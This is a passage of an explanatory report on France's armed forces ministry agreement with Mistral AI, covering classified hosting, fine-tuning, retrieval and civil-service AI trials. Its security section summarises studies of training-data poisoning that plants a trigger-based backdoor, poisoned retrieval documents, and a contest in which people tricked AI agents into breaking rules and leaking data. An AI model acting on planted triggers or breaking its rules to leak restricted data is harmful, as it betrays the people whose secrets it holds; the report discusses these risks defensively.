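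**CEA**, the atomic energy commission, is the largest of the three. Several ministries share responsibility for it. Its civil branches work on nuclear reactors and other low-carbon energy, microelectronics, physics, biology and climate science. Its military branch, the Direction des applications militaires, designs, makes and dismantles France's nuclear warheads and is responsible for the reactors that power the navy's submarines and aircraft carrier. Since France ended nuclear testing in 1996, the branch has used supercomputers and laser experiments to check that the warheads would still work.

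A language model could help in any of these branches. The civil side has to dismantle old reactors and laboratories, and its engineers need to learn from paper files what their predecessors built. Scientists throughout the organisation write code and have far more papers to read than they have time for.

The agreement gives CEA access as an institution, and neither the ministry nor Mistral has said which branch will use it. The only users could turn out to be a civil laboratory in Grenoble and an administrative office in Paris. The published terms therefore do not support razomua.media's *French Army Signs Contract With Mistral AI*, which treats the agreement as the entry of AI into France's nuclear defence infrastructure because a defence contract includes CEA.

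If the military branch does place an order, the most likely uses are still searching documents and writing code, because engineers calculate the behaviour of a warhead with physics programs tested against past explosions. Security officials would also have to approve the model for a network that holds some of the state's most closely guarded secrets. CEA builds the warheads, but the navy and the air force operate the submarines, aircraft and missiles that carry them, and only the president can order their use. Putting a Mistral model into that chain of command would require a government decision and then a separate technical project, and a purchasing agreement provides neither.

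The announcement does not exclude CEA's military branch, and the ministry has published no list of forbidden systems. CEA may use Mistral's products, but the public does not know where in CEA or for what.

### Money

The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value, its ceiling or any minimum order. The "$14B" figure given for the deal in one headline is Mistral's valuation from a funding round three months before notification.

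In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print computer chips, invested €1.3 billion for a stake of around 11%, and Mistral gave its valuation after the round as €11.7 billion, according to Reuters' *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). That was around $13.7 billion, which SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI raises $2B led by semiconductor equipment maker ASML* (2025) rounded up to $14 billion in its headline. Articles on the military agreement then cited the valuation to show how large Mistral had become, which made it easy to mistake for the value of the contract.

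The €11.7 billion figure is far too high for a three-year contract. The ministry expected to spend more than €400 million on all its defence AI in 2026. At €400 million a year, €11.7 billion would cover about 29 years of that spending.

SiliconANGLE also lists Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, among the investors in that round. The state therefore owned a small part of Mistral when its armed forces ministry became a customer. This is common in French defence, where the state holds shares in several of its main suppliers, but it gives the public another reason to want to see the price.

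The agreement signals that France wants a domestic AI industry inside its defence planning, and Army Recognition argues that this matters more than the lack of a stated value. But a ministry can send that signal without spending much. It would issue the same press release whether it went on to order €2 million or €100 million of licences, and only the larger order would change how the forces work or make much difference to Mistral's accounts.

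### Other unpublished terms

An exclusivity clause could bind either party. The ministry might have promised to buy certain kinds of AI only from Mistral. Such a promise is unlikely to cover all AI, since Airbus announced its own framework agreement with the DGA six days before Mistral's was notified, and the ministry already had an in-house assistant, GenIAl. The ministry might also want to stop Mistral from selling models trained on French military data to other customers. It would have good reason to ask for such a clause, given Mistral's business with Luxembourg and Helsing. It is not public whether the ministry did so, or which side owns the weights of an adapted model.

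Neither side has said which versions of the models the agreement covers. At the time of notification, Mistral's biggest model was Mistral Large 3, which was two weeks old, had 675 billion weights and was released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its successor, Large 4, came out in October 2026 with a trillion weights and under Mistral's own licence. An agreement limited to the products of December 2025 would have left the forces a generation behind after ten months. Rondepierre's reference to Mistral's "most advanced" solutions suggests that AMIAD negotiated access to new releases, but he may only have meant it as praise for the supplier.

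Service levels are the supplier's promises about how quickly an engineer responds when something breaks, how soon the company repairs a security flaw, and how much downtime the customer must accept. They are harder to write for self-hosted software because the customer runs the machines and each side can blame the other for a failure. Mistral's staff cannot log in remotely to a classified network to examine a fault, so the company needs people with security clearance who can travel to the site. A headquarters that relies on the software would want to know how many such people Mistral has.

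The ministry also has not published any contractual limits on use, such as a ban on connecting a model to weapons. Mistral's ordinary terms of service may apply, or the two sides may have replaced them.

It is also unclear what happens when the agreement ends in December 2028. The ministry can keep running any Apache-licensed model indefinitely. If the licence for a proprietary model is permanent, the forces can keep using that model, though it will slowly go out of date. If the licence expires with the agreement, they will have to sign a new contract or remove the software from every network that uses it.

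## Running and adapting Mistral's models on French military machines

When the framework agreement became public, Mistral promised to deploy its products on France's own infrastructure and to fine-tune models on defence data, as Marchandon reported. The ministry therefore has to find machines for the models and give the models, and probably some of Mistral's engineers, access to its documents. Neither side has said which machines or documents will be used. However, the ministry has described several of its computers and networks, and the techniques for running and adapting language models on closed networks are well known.

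### Asgard

The ministry's largest known AI computer is Asgard, a classified supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, a fort in Suresnes on the western edge of Paris. The name is short for *Architecture souveraine de génération d'intelligence artificielle pour la recherche et la défense*. Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced the project at the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2024. In October the ministry said it had awarded the contract to a consortium of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, and Orange, the French telecoms company. The consortium was to deliver the machine in autumn 2025 and have it fully working by the end of the year.

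The supercomputer was inaugurated on 4 September 2025, according to the French headlines collected in OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025). A ministry text reposted in AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026) gives the same month. Neither account gives a date for full operation, and some processors may not have been ready for use at the inauguration.

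Lecornu declined to disclose the machine's capacity when he announced it, Ruitenberg reported in *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024). The ministry's contract announcement also omitted the number and type of chips. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes a dense cluster of AI accelerators with fast links and storage, but it names no chip and cites no source for these details. The chips are very probably Nvidia's. Rondepierre, AMIAD's director, had told the Assemblée nationale that the ministry depended on Nvidia for graphics processors, though he did not mention Asgard in that answer.

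The ministry calls Asgard Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer dedicated to AI. Outsiders can't check this, because governments rarely publish the capacity of their classified machines. More is known about civilian machines. Finland's LUMI, which Ruitenberg named as Europe's fastest supercomputer in 2024, performs 380 million billion calculations per second. Germany inaugurated a faster machine than LUMI, JUPITER, the day after Asgard's inauguration.

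Asgard has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearance maintain it, so HPE's staff in the United States cannot log in to repair it or read its data. The ministry intends the machine for its own forces and for French defence companies, which can run their software on the secret data there instead of taking the data away. Lecornu also wanted to lend computing time to the higher education ministry and other departments, as the atomic energy commission had done in the 1960s.

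A company such as Mistral could use Asgard to fine-tune a model on documents that may not leave the state's premises. Army Recognition illustrated its article on the Mistral agreement with a photograph of Asgard, but neither the ministry nor the company has said that Mistral's models run on it. Anyone using the models there would have to share the machine with teams working on radar, sonar and satellite images. Rondepierre had warned MPs that the machine the ministry was then buying would be obsolete within a few years.

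### Intradef and Artemis.IA

Most of the ministry's staff will never use Asgard directly. They work on Intradef, the internal network that also carries GenIAl. In February 2025 the Ministère des Armées listed the investments that had made GenIAl possible, and three of them could serve a Mistral product equally well:

- C1DR, a cloud on Intradef, meaning a shared pool of the ministry's own servers on which many applications can run;
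- Artemis.IA, the ministry's platform for AI services;
- processors that the ministry bought and installed on the network.

Artemis.IA, a programme the ministry entrusted to Thales and Atos, took a long time to become useful. When an MP complained that it still had no concrete results, Rondepierre replied that he had conceived it in 2015 to store and process large amounts of data, and that he and his colleagues had probably been right a little too early. He cited the ministry's chatbot as evidence that some of the work had paid off.

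Intradef would be the most natural place to run an office assistant from Mistral, because the users and servers are already there. This is an inference, since the ministry has not said where it has installed any of the company's products.

Responsibility for the machines has also moved. On 1 September 2025, three days before Asgard's inauguration, the ministry created the digital commissariat that the minister had announced in January, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025). Rondepierre had looked forward to this because he wanted another body to provide the supercomputer, hosting and software as services, so that AMIAD could concentrate on applications.

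Ships and field headquarters are harder to serve because they can lose their connection to France for hours or days. Any model they rely on has to run on board or in a vehicle, using whatever electricity is available. Rondepierre told MPs that for this reason the agency tries to do as well as possible with as little as possible, so these users will probably get the smallest models.

### Why one model needs several copies

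France has two levels of classified information, *secret* and *très secret*. Below them is *diffusion restreinte*, the most sensitive level allowed on Intradef. Each level has its own networks, and the state keeps them apart so that an intruder or a careless user on one cannot reach the next. A document can move fairly easily from a lower network to a higher one, but moving it down requires a formal review to make sure it contains nothing secret.

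Running a language model on a server shared by two networks would connect them. The server holds users' questions and documents in memory while it prepares answers, and a fault could send one person's text to another. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. A similar bug on a shared military server could show the name of an operation to someone in the payroll office.

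So the ministry needs at least one copy of a model, with its own processors, for each classification level at which it wants to use it. The copies can start out identical, but once engineers fine-tune one on secret documents, they have to treat its weights as secret too, because the model may reproduce parts of those documents. They can't then move that copy down to Intradef. They can use a model fine-tuned only on unclassified manuals at every level.

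Access to some information is also restricted within a classification level. An officer cleared for *secret* still needs a reason to see each secret file, and keeping a separate copy of the model for each level doesn't enforce that rule.

### From delivery to daily use

The ministry has not published how it installs or adapts Mistral's models. An organisation with a closed network generally proceeds as follows.

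The supplier delivers the weights as large files, along with the program that runs them and a file that defines how the model splits text into fragments. If the model is open-weight, the customer can download all of this. Before opening anything, the customer's engineers compute a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes completely if a single weight differs, and compare it with the one the supplier has sent separately. They also check the file format, because some older formats can carry hidden commands that run when a computer loads the file, while newer ones hold only numbers.

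Staff then have to move the files to the isolated network, either on an encrypted disk that they have scanned for malicious software or through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets signals travel in only one direction. A 200-gigabyte model takes about 27 minutes to pass through a diode that handles one gigabit per second. Because no data can return through the diode, the supplier receives no usage statistics or error reports that way.

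Before people use the system, a designated official has to approve it, a step French administrations call *homologation*. The official reads the security test results, decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable and takes formal responsibility for them. The approval covers the whole installation, from the user accounts to the machine room, and usually lasts for a limited time. The ministry also has to test how a language model behaves, which AMIAD does for outside tools in its audits. Conventional software that passes a test will normally pass it again, but a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Testers therefore have to ask each question many times and count the failures.

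Once the official has signed, engineers load the weights into the graphics processors' memory, where they stay. An officer opens a page on the internal network, logs in and types a request. The server processes requests from many people together, which takes far less computing time than handling them one at a time. Using the model does not change its weights, so the software adds the earlier conversation to each new request to let the model use it in its answer.

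The system should also log who asked what, which documents the software consulted and which version of the model answered, because investigators will need this record after a leak or a bad decision. The logs contain the same sensitive text as the conversations and need the same protection. Army Recognition writes that on Asgard "everything is instrumented for audit", again without naming a source. The ministry also needs good logs to find out which answers were wrong. If it wants Mistral to correct a fault, either someone has to rewrite the example without secrets, or a Mistral engineer with security clearance has to examine it on site.

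The ministry has to repeat nearly all of this for each update, and careful administrators keep the old version so they can go back to it. Users of Mistral's commercial service may get a new model the day it comes out, whereas a classified network can easily be months behind. One advantage of the delay is that no outsider can change the model a headquarters is using in the middle of an operation.

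### How much memory a model takes

The size of the machine depends first on the number of weights, also called parameters, and on how precisely the computer stores each one. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes. A model with 100 billion parameters then takes up

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model takes up 50 gigabytes. Engineers shrink it by quantisation, which means rounding the weights. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so they divide the weights into small groups, store a scale for each group and round every weight to the nearest of the 16 steps on that scale. The scales add a little to the total. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the rounded model, while the 16-bit version needs at least three such processors.

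Rounding changes the model slightly. Accuracy often drops only a little on ordinary text, but it drops more on rare words and long calculations. The loss on rare words matters for the ministry because it uses many acronyms. Tests should therefore use the rounded version that people will work with, rather than the original.

The server also needs memory beyond what the weights occupy. For every fragment of text in an open conversation, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In a typical design with 88 layers, these take about 0.36 megabytes per fragment. One user who pastes in a report of 10,000 fragments therefore occupies 3.6 gigabytes, and twenty such users occupy 72 gigabytes, more than the rounded model itself. If the ministry sizes its machines by the weights alone, the assistant will work well in a demonstration but become very slow when many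 people use it at once.

Mistral Large 3, one of Mistral's largest models, has 675 billion parameters. It uses only some of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which reduces computation, but all of them have to be in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, they take up 1,350 gigabytes, which requires at least 17 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing them at 4 bits reduces this to about 340 gigabytes and at least five processors. Each additional classification level needs its own set of processors.

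### Fine-tuning step by step

Mistral trained its models mostly on public text, which contains little about how a French logistics regiment words a request. Fine-tuning corrects this with a much smaller set of examples. For instance, the army could fine-tune a model to turn a mechanic's notes into a standard fault report.

1. Engineers collect several thousand pairs of notes and finished reports, remove the bad ones and check the classification of each.
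2. They set some pairs aside for testing and do not train on them.
3. They train the model on the rest much as Mistral trained the original, except that it now has to predict the finished report from the mechanic's notes.
4. After one or more passes through the examples, the engineers try the model on the pairs they set aside. They also give it ordinary tasks, since a model that has seen nothing but fault reports for a week may get worse at everything else.

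Getting the training examples may be harder than the training itself. In a white paper from Teratec (2025), a French association for high-performance computing, Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the DGA, and Michaël Krajecki, AMIAD's head of research, wrote that data is scarcer in defence than elsewhere and particularly sensitive. Much of it comes from specialised sensors such as radars and sonars. Reports and manuals are easier to use, but a language model can't read sensor recordings without additional training or other software. The work required by Mistral's promise to fine-tune on "defence data" therefore varies greatly with the type of data.

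Full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, also takes far more memory than running the model. With the usual method, the computer stores the weight, its latest correction, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past corrections for each parameter, which takes about 16 bytes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,600 gigabytes, eight times what it needs to answer questions.

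### Low-rank adaptation

Most organisations avoid this cost by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common technique, low-rank adaptation.

A language model's weights are arranged in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. Take one with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, and call it W. Full fine-tuning may alter all 150,994,944 of its values. In low-rank adaptation, engineers freeze W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

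W′ = W + BA

If the rank is 16, B has 12,288 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 12,288 columns. Each contains 196,608 values, so the engineers train 393,216 values, or 0.26% of the original number. Multiplying B by A still gives a full grid of 12,288 by 12,288, so every weight in W can shift. The weights cannot all shift independently, however, because every change has to be a combination of the same 16 patterns. At the start B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. (In practice engineers also multiply BA by a fixed number that controls the strength of the change.)

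The method assumes that a new task needs only a simple change to the model, which is usually true for a house style or a document format. Hu and colleagues tested it on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and found that the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, with results about as good as those of full fine-tuning on their tasks. Two years later, in *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) also rounded the frozen weights to 4 bits and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte processor. A small team could therefore adapt a medium-sized Mistral model on a server in a locked room, without waiting for time on Asgard.

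The trained addition, called an adapter, takes up only about 236 megabytes for 300 matrices of this size at 16 bits. The ministry could keep one shared model on a network and load a different adapter for the navy's maintenance crews, the army's lawyers or the translators, each with its own list of permitted users. An adapter trained on secret reports is itself secret, but the secrets are in a small file that an administrator can lock away or delete.

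Low-rank adaptation would be the obvious choice for adapting Mistral's models, and the ministry may already have used it on GenIAl's chat model. No public source confirms that the ministry has used it for either.

### Looking documents up instead

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts. If the tightening torque for a wheel bolt in the workshop manual changes from 400 to 450 newton-metres, someone has to train the model again, and it may still sometimes give the old figure. For this kind of question, engineers normally use retrieval, in which the software looks up documents when the user asks.

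They first cut the documents into passages of a few hundred words. A separate small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists, and the software stores the lists in an index. When a mechanic asks about the wheel bolt, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the prompt above the question. The language model then writes its answer from those passages, and the page can show the source of each statement.

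An administrator can update a retrieval system by replacing a file, and remove a document by deleting it from the index. Neither is possible with a fine-tuned model, because nobody can identify which weights hold a particular report. Retrieval is less useful for teaching a model skills. A model with a thousand examples of good orders in its index won't necessarily write a good order, because only a few examples fit into the prompt. Retrieval also fails when the search misses the right passage, which happens often with old scans, or with an acronym that the navy and the medical service use for different things.

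The two methods work well together, with fine-tuning shaping the form and vocabulary of the answer and retrieval supplying its content. Most of the likely uses of Mistral's products, such as searching maintenance libraries and summarising reports, would rely mainly on retrieval. This helps security because indexed documents can keep their access rights.

### Secrets that come back out

A model can repeat parts of its training text word for word. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) at least half the time. That novel appears in many places online, and the model had memorised little of most of the other books they tested.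 A secret report that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be reproduced than a famous novel.

The difference comes largely from repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a passage about a thousand times more often if it appeared ten times in the training data than if it appeared once. Military paperwork is repetitive. The same paragraph about a base's fuel stocks may appear in the daily report, the weekly summary and twenty forwarded emails. Fine-tuning then passes over the whole set several times.

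The first precaution is therefore to delete duplicates, and the second is to remove names, coordinates and frequencies that the task doesn't need. Engineers can also plant invented secrets in the training data, such as a false code number, and then try to extract them from the trained model. If they succeed, real secrets may be extractable too. These steps don't eliminate the risk, so the ministry should still classify the finished model at the level of the most sensitive document in its training data.

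Such a model is a problem even among people with the right clearance, because it answers everybody from the same weights. It cannot detect that a passage came from a file on submarines and that the person asking works on helicopters. Engineers can instruct the model to refuse, but instructions are weak protection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, some of them by obtaining data that the user had no right to see. That is only about 3% of attempts, but an attacker can try again, and every agent in the contest broke its rules at least once.

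The reliable way to stop a model from revealing text to users who may not read it is to keep that text away from the model. With retrieval, the software can check the user's rights before it searches, so restricted passages never reach the prompt. With fine-tuning, the ministry has to limit access to the whole model or adapter to people who may read all its training data.

Both solutions conflict with what the ministry hopes to gain. Rondepierre wanted to combine the intelligence, equipment and logistics data that the ministry keeps apart, and he said his main challenge for 2025 was finding technical ways to do so. Part of the difficulty is that facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. A fuel delivery, a cancelled leave and an order for cold-weather boots may each be unclassified, but a clerk using a model that can read all three could learn where a regiment is going.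 Restricting access to individual documents does not prevent this. The ministry can limit which collections a user may search at once and have someone check the logs for unusual patterns.

### Poisoned data and invented answers

An enemy may also try to plant text in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a rare trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. That number hardly changed with the size of the model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

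Gibberish is easy to notice, and Mistral's largest models are many times bigger than those in the experiment, so the figure of 250 may not apply exactly to them. It is still uncomfortably small, since 250 reports would be only one in 200 of a fine-tuning set of 50,000. The ministry can reduce the risk by recording where every training document came from and leaving out text that outsiders could have written. Captured documents are the riskiest to include, because an enemy who expects to lose them can tamper with them first.

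Army Recognition suggests that French forces could use Mistral's tools to exploit such documents. Retrieval suits that job better than training, but false texts can still corrupt its answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to a collection of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Their texts closely resembled the question, so the search ranked them first. An intelligence unit should therefore keep captured material in a separate index, label every answer that draws on it, and look for a second source.

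Even with clean data, a language model sometimes invents an answer. Retrieval lowers the error rate, though by less than some suppliers have suggested. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked more than 200 questions of commercial legal research tools that look up cases and statutes before answering. The tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Those products dated from 2024. Newer models will probably do better, but they are likely to still sometimes cite a real document that does not support the claim, as some of these tools did. A hurried officer who sees the right manual cited may well not open it to check.

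To help officers catch errors, the page can display the quoted passage next to the sentence that relies on it, so that checking takes seconds. The model can also decline to answer if the search has found nothing relevant. Army Recognition also lists human validation as a condition for military use. That works for a translated maintenance manual, where a mechanic will notice nonsense, but much less well for a summary of 400 intelligence reports that no person has read. For such tasks, the ministry would have to measure the error rate in advance, using reports that its analysts have already summarized correctly.

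## Albert and the civil service: building AI in-house, then turning to Mistral

The French civil service first built its own AI tools and later brought in Mistral. DINUM, the state's digital directorate, launched an AI incubator called ALLiaNCE in the summer of 2023. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the incubator tested small tools with volunteers in ministries, local state offices and public agencies. The best known was Albert, built by engineers at Etalab, DINUM's data and AI department.

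### A chatbot for the front desk

In April 2024 DINUM presented Albert as a sovereign and open tool, "créé par et pour des agents publics" (created by and for public officials). The agency planned to bring it to France services, a network of local counters where advisers help people with pensions, taxes, benefits and other paperwork. An adviser could type in a visitor's question and get a draft answer with its sources. The team adapted its early models from Meta's Llama and Mistral's open-weight releases, so Albert used Mistral's work almost from the start.

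By January 2025 the chatbot was in 35 France services centres, according to DINUM, out of more than 2,700. DINUM's *Ressources* lists a feedback session held in April on it and on a similar assistant for officials who answer questions about labour law. It isn't clear how often Albert's answers were wrong or how many centres kept it. The good results in the April 2024 press release, including a fall in average response time from seven days to three, are for a different tool, which helps officials reply to members of the public.

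In June 2026 DINUM left the Albert chatbot out of the shared tools it recommended to state employees. That doesn't prove that France services dropped it, because many of the advisers there work for local authorities or associations. But the chatbot clearly never became the civil service's everyday assistant. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the national audit court (Cour des comptes), called the state's use of AI in its own work "très décevante" (very disappointing) and found that the administration was behind overall.

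### Albert API

Albert API is the part of Albert that lasted. It is a gateway through which other state software can use AI models. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules that lets one program call on another.) If a ministry's case-handling software has to summarise a letter, for example, it sends the text to Albert API with an access key and the name of a model. The gateway checks the key and the account's quota, passes the text to the model and returns the summary, so the ministry doesn't need its own graphics processors.

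Etalab opened the public code repository in July 2024 and has since renamed the software, as Etalab's *OpenGateLLM* (2024) records. Small digital teams inside the administration then tested the service for about five months, until April 2025. According to DINUM's *Introduction*, any state employee can now apply for access and receive credentials within 24 hours. The gateway offers text generation, speech recognition, text recognition and document search. Its request formats follow OpenAI's wherever possible, so developers can move an application between OpenAI's service and Albert API without rewriting much of it.

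Albert API runs on machines owned by Outscale, a French cloud company with the SecNumCloud qualification. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants this qualification to cloud services that meet strict security rules and are protected from non-European law. DINUM promises that the gateway keeps no trace of conversations and sends no data out over the internet.

The models come from several countries. In October 2026, DINUM's *Modèles disponibles* listed these among others:

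- gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, for complex general tasks;
- Mistral Small 3.2 and the smaller Ministral 3, for moderate and simple ones;
- Qwen3-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for writing code;
- Whisper, also from OpenAI, for transcription;
- LightOnOCR, from the French company LightOn, for reading scanned pages.

DINUM changes this list often. It planned to replace Qwen3-Coder with a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, on 31 October. It warned that the DeepSeek model might censor some answers and advised people to use it only for code. It also planned to replace Mistral Small with Google's Gemma 4 on 1 December, which would leave Ministral 3, with about 9 billion parameters, as the only Mistral model open to every Albert API user.

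Developers can request a model by a generic name, such as "openweight-medium", and DINUM decides which model that name refers to. This makes frequent model changes less disruptive, but each ministry still has to check that its application works with the new model.

Mistral's stronger model, Medium 3.5, is also on the list, but only for partner ministries that request it. DINUM tells everyone else to use gpt-oss-120b. It doesn't explain the restriction, but computing costs may be part of the reason. Medium 3.5 uses all 128 billion of its parameters for each token, while gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion, so Mistral's model needs about 25 times as much computation.

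### The trial with 10,000 civil servants

By the spring of 2025, DINUM was looking beyond its own tools. With the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, it invited companies to propose generative AI products already on the market that could extend the Albert base. Laurent Marcangeli, the civil service minister until that October, announced a partnership to "equip 10,000 civil servants" with Mistral's tools. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) gives the eventual goal as making le Chat, the company's chatbot, available to all 5.7 million public servants. That number includes hospital and local authority staff, who do not work for the state's ministries.

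DINUM gave officials its own chat page, the Assistant, which ran on a Mistral model. The French Ministry of the Economy helped pay for the trial and published the funding agreement. Under that agreement, DINUM had to deliver an assistant by the end of 2025, running Mistral Medium 3 or a later version on dedicated Outscale machines with SecNumCloud protection. DINUM could spend up to €129,849.19 of the ministry's money, which covered only part of the trial's cost. DINUM and the ministry also wanted to record how officials used the tool, to guide purchasing decisions from mid-2026.

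The trial ran from December 2025 to June 2026. The state's directorate for public transformation (DITP) studied it with researchers from Inria, INSA Rennes and the CNRS, and published the results in *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). Of the testers in the finance and justice ministries who answered questionnaires, 75% found the Assistant useful for their job, 65% would recommend it to a colleague, and two thirds thought it saved them time.

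The researchers also ran a small experiment, asking 33 volunteers to summarise a six-page document and answer a chain of emails. One group had the Assistant for the summary and the other had it for the emails. Two independent markers graded the work out of 20.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Grade without AI | Grade with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reply | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
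| Summary | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

These gains are believable but modest, and, as DITP itself warns, far too few people took part to generalise the results to the whole civil service. The questionnaires are also limited by who answered them. Senior grades made up 86% of the sample, only a fifth of the testers were beginners, and replies from the finance ministries fell from 1,359 in December to 465 in June. People who had lost interest in the tool were probably less likely to fill in the last form.

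DITP published no error rate for the Assistant. In June, 76% of the finance ministry testers named possible errors as a risk, and 60% named leaks of sensitive data. One manager said the tool generally saved no time, because managers have to approve everything. DITP calls this kind of hidden work a "supervision debt", because drafts come faster but somebody still has to check them.

Usage was moderate. According to DINUM's *L'Assistant*, the 10,000 users sent just over half a million messages in six months, an average of about two a week each.

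The most awkward result for Mistral was that 57% of testers thought other generative AI tools met their needs better. Still, three quarters found the Assistant useful, so Carbon (2026) goes too far in *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* by attacking the state for choosing an AI that serves its staff badly. The quality gap is a security problem as well as an annoyance, because an official who finds the approved assistant too limited may paste a letter into ChatGPT instead. In DITP's survey of public employees, *Perception des agents publics sur l’arrivée de l’IA au travail* (2026), 55% said they used AI tools outside the official framework, and weak official tools were among the three main obstacles they named. The Assistant did reduce such use, since 56% of its testers said they used non-sovereign tools less often at work.

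### The universities' trial

Higher education has a separate trial, run by Amue, an agency that provides shared software and services to universities. In April 2025, the education ministry asked Amue to prepare a sovereign AI service for the sector. Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026), the slides for a February 2026 web conference, offered institutions access to Mistral Medium 3.1 immediately and to le Chat from late March. The Medium model runs in a regional data centre in Rennes.

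Amue divided the computing capacity into 540 shares, and 72 institutions had reserved 95% of them by the time of the conference. Each share allows 150,000 tokens a day, enough to process perhaps fifteen long reports. The median institution took five shares, or about 75 such reports a day for all its staff. That is enough for a student chatbot or a purchasing office, both among the planned uses, but not for a whole university.

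Amue will base a framework agreement on what it learns, and plans to put it out to tender across Europe. Institutions would then sign follow-on contracts under the agreement. Amue had not decided whether to choose one supplier or several. Mistral has an early lead but could still lose the tender.

### Where the single assistant stands

On 16 June 2026 the government opened the Assistant to about one million state employees, Boursorama's *l'État généralise le recours à un assistant IA pour les agents* (2026) reported. Sébastien Lecornu, who was armed forces minister when AMIAD signed its memorandum with Mistral, was by then prime minister. The rollout still used Mistral's models and was expected to cost around €700,000, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). It is unclear what that figure includes, but at about 70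 cents per person it might cover installation and light use, and hardly a year of heavy use.

The government had also promised a "unique et souverain" (single and sovereign) assistant for all public employees by the end of 2026. In July the MP Antoine Valentin asked, in the written question *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, where it would run and whether that infrastructure would be SecNumCloud-qualified. The trial version ran on Outscale's qualified machines. In April DINUM's director, Stéphanie Schaer, had told a parliamentary inquiry that the state's shared AI base relied on partnerships with Outscale and Mistral (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). The full service therefore probably runs on Outscale's machines too.

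By early December many state employees could use the Assistant, but it was not the only such tool. In a report on AI in public administration, three state inspectorates (IGF, IGAS and IGA, 2026) found that ministries were still developing similar general-purpose tools separately, including the armed forces ministry's GenIAl. In its *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État*, published in June, DINUM expected ministries' own tools to converge with the shared ones during 2026 and allowed administrations to buy paid versions of ChatGPT or Claude, with precautions. The free version of Mistral's chatbot is in the same restricted category as the free version of ChatGPT, and officials may give it only information that could be made public.

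The number of people using the Assistant since June is also unclear. In November, DINUM's page on it still gave only figures from the trial and described many of the planned links with the state's office software as under development.

A decree of 26 November 2026 turns DINUM into a new authority, Ariane, on 1 January 2027. SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026) explains that Ariane can make shared digital tools compulsory for state services, which may then opt out only temporarily and with reasons. Using that power for the Assistant could make it the "single" assistant, a few months late. GenIAl's users could also be affected, but it is unclear how far the power would extend into the armed forces ministry's office networks.

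### Albert, the Assistant and the military agreement compared

| | Albert API | The Assistant | Military agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | DINUM builds the gateway | DINUM provides the chat page, Mistral the model | Mistral, with AMIAD overseeing |
| Who owns the models | OpenAI, Google, Mistral and others, mostly under open licences | Mistral | Mistral; rights to adapted models undisclosed |
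| Hosting | Outscale, SecNumCloud | Outscale, SecNumCloud during the trial | "France's own infrastructure"; sites undisclosed |
| Data | Unclassified administrative data | Unclassified administrative data | Includes defence data; classification levels undisclosed |
| Users | State developers and their applications | 10,000 in the trial, then open to about one million | Forces, ministry and attached bodies; number undisclosed |
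| Contract | Cloud hosting; most models free to use | Partnership; some trial terms public | Three-year framework agreement; text unpublished |
| Published results | Model list and usage limits; no error rate found | Satisfaction, time and quality | None |

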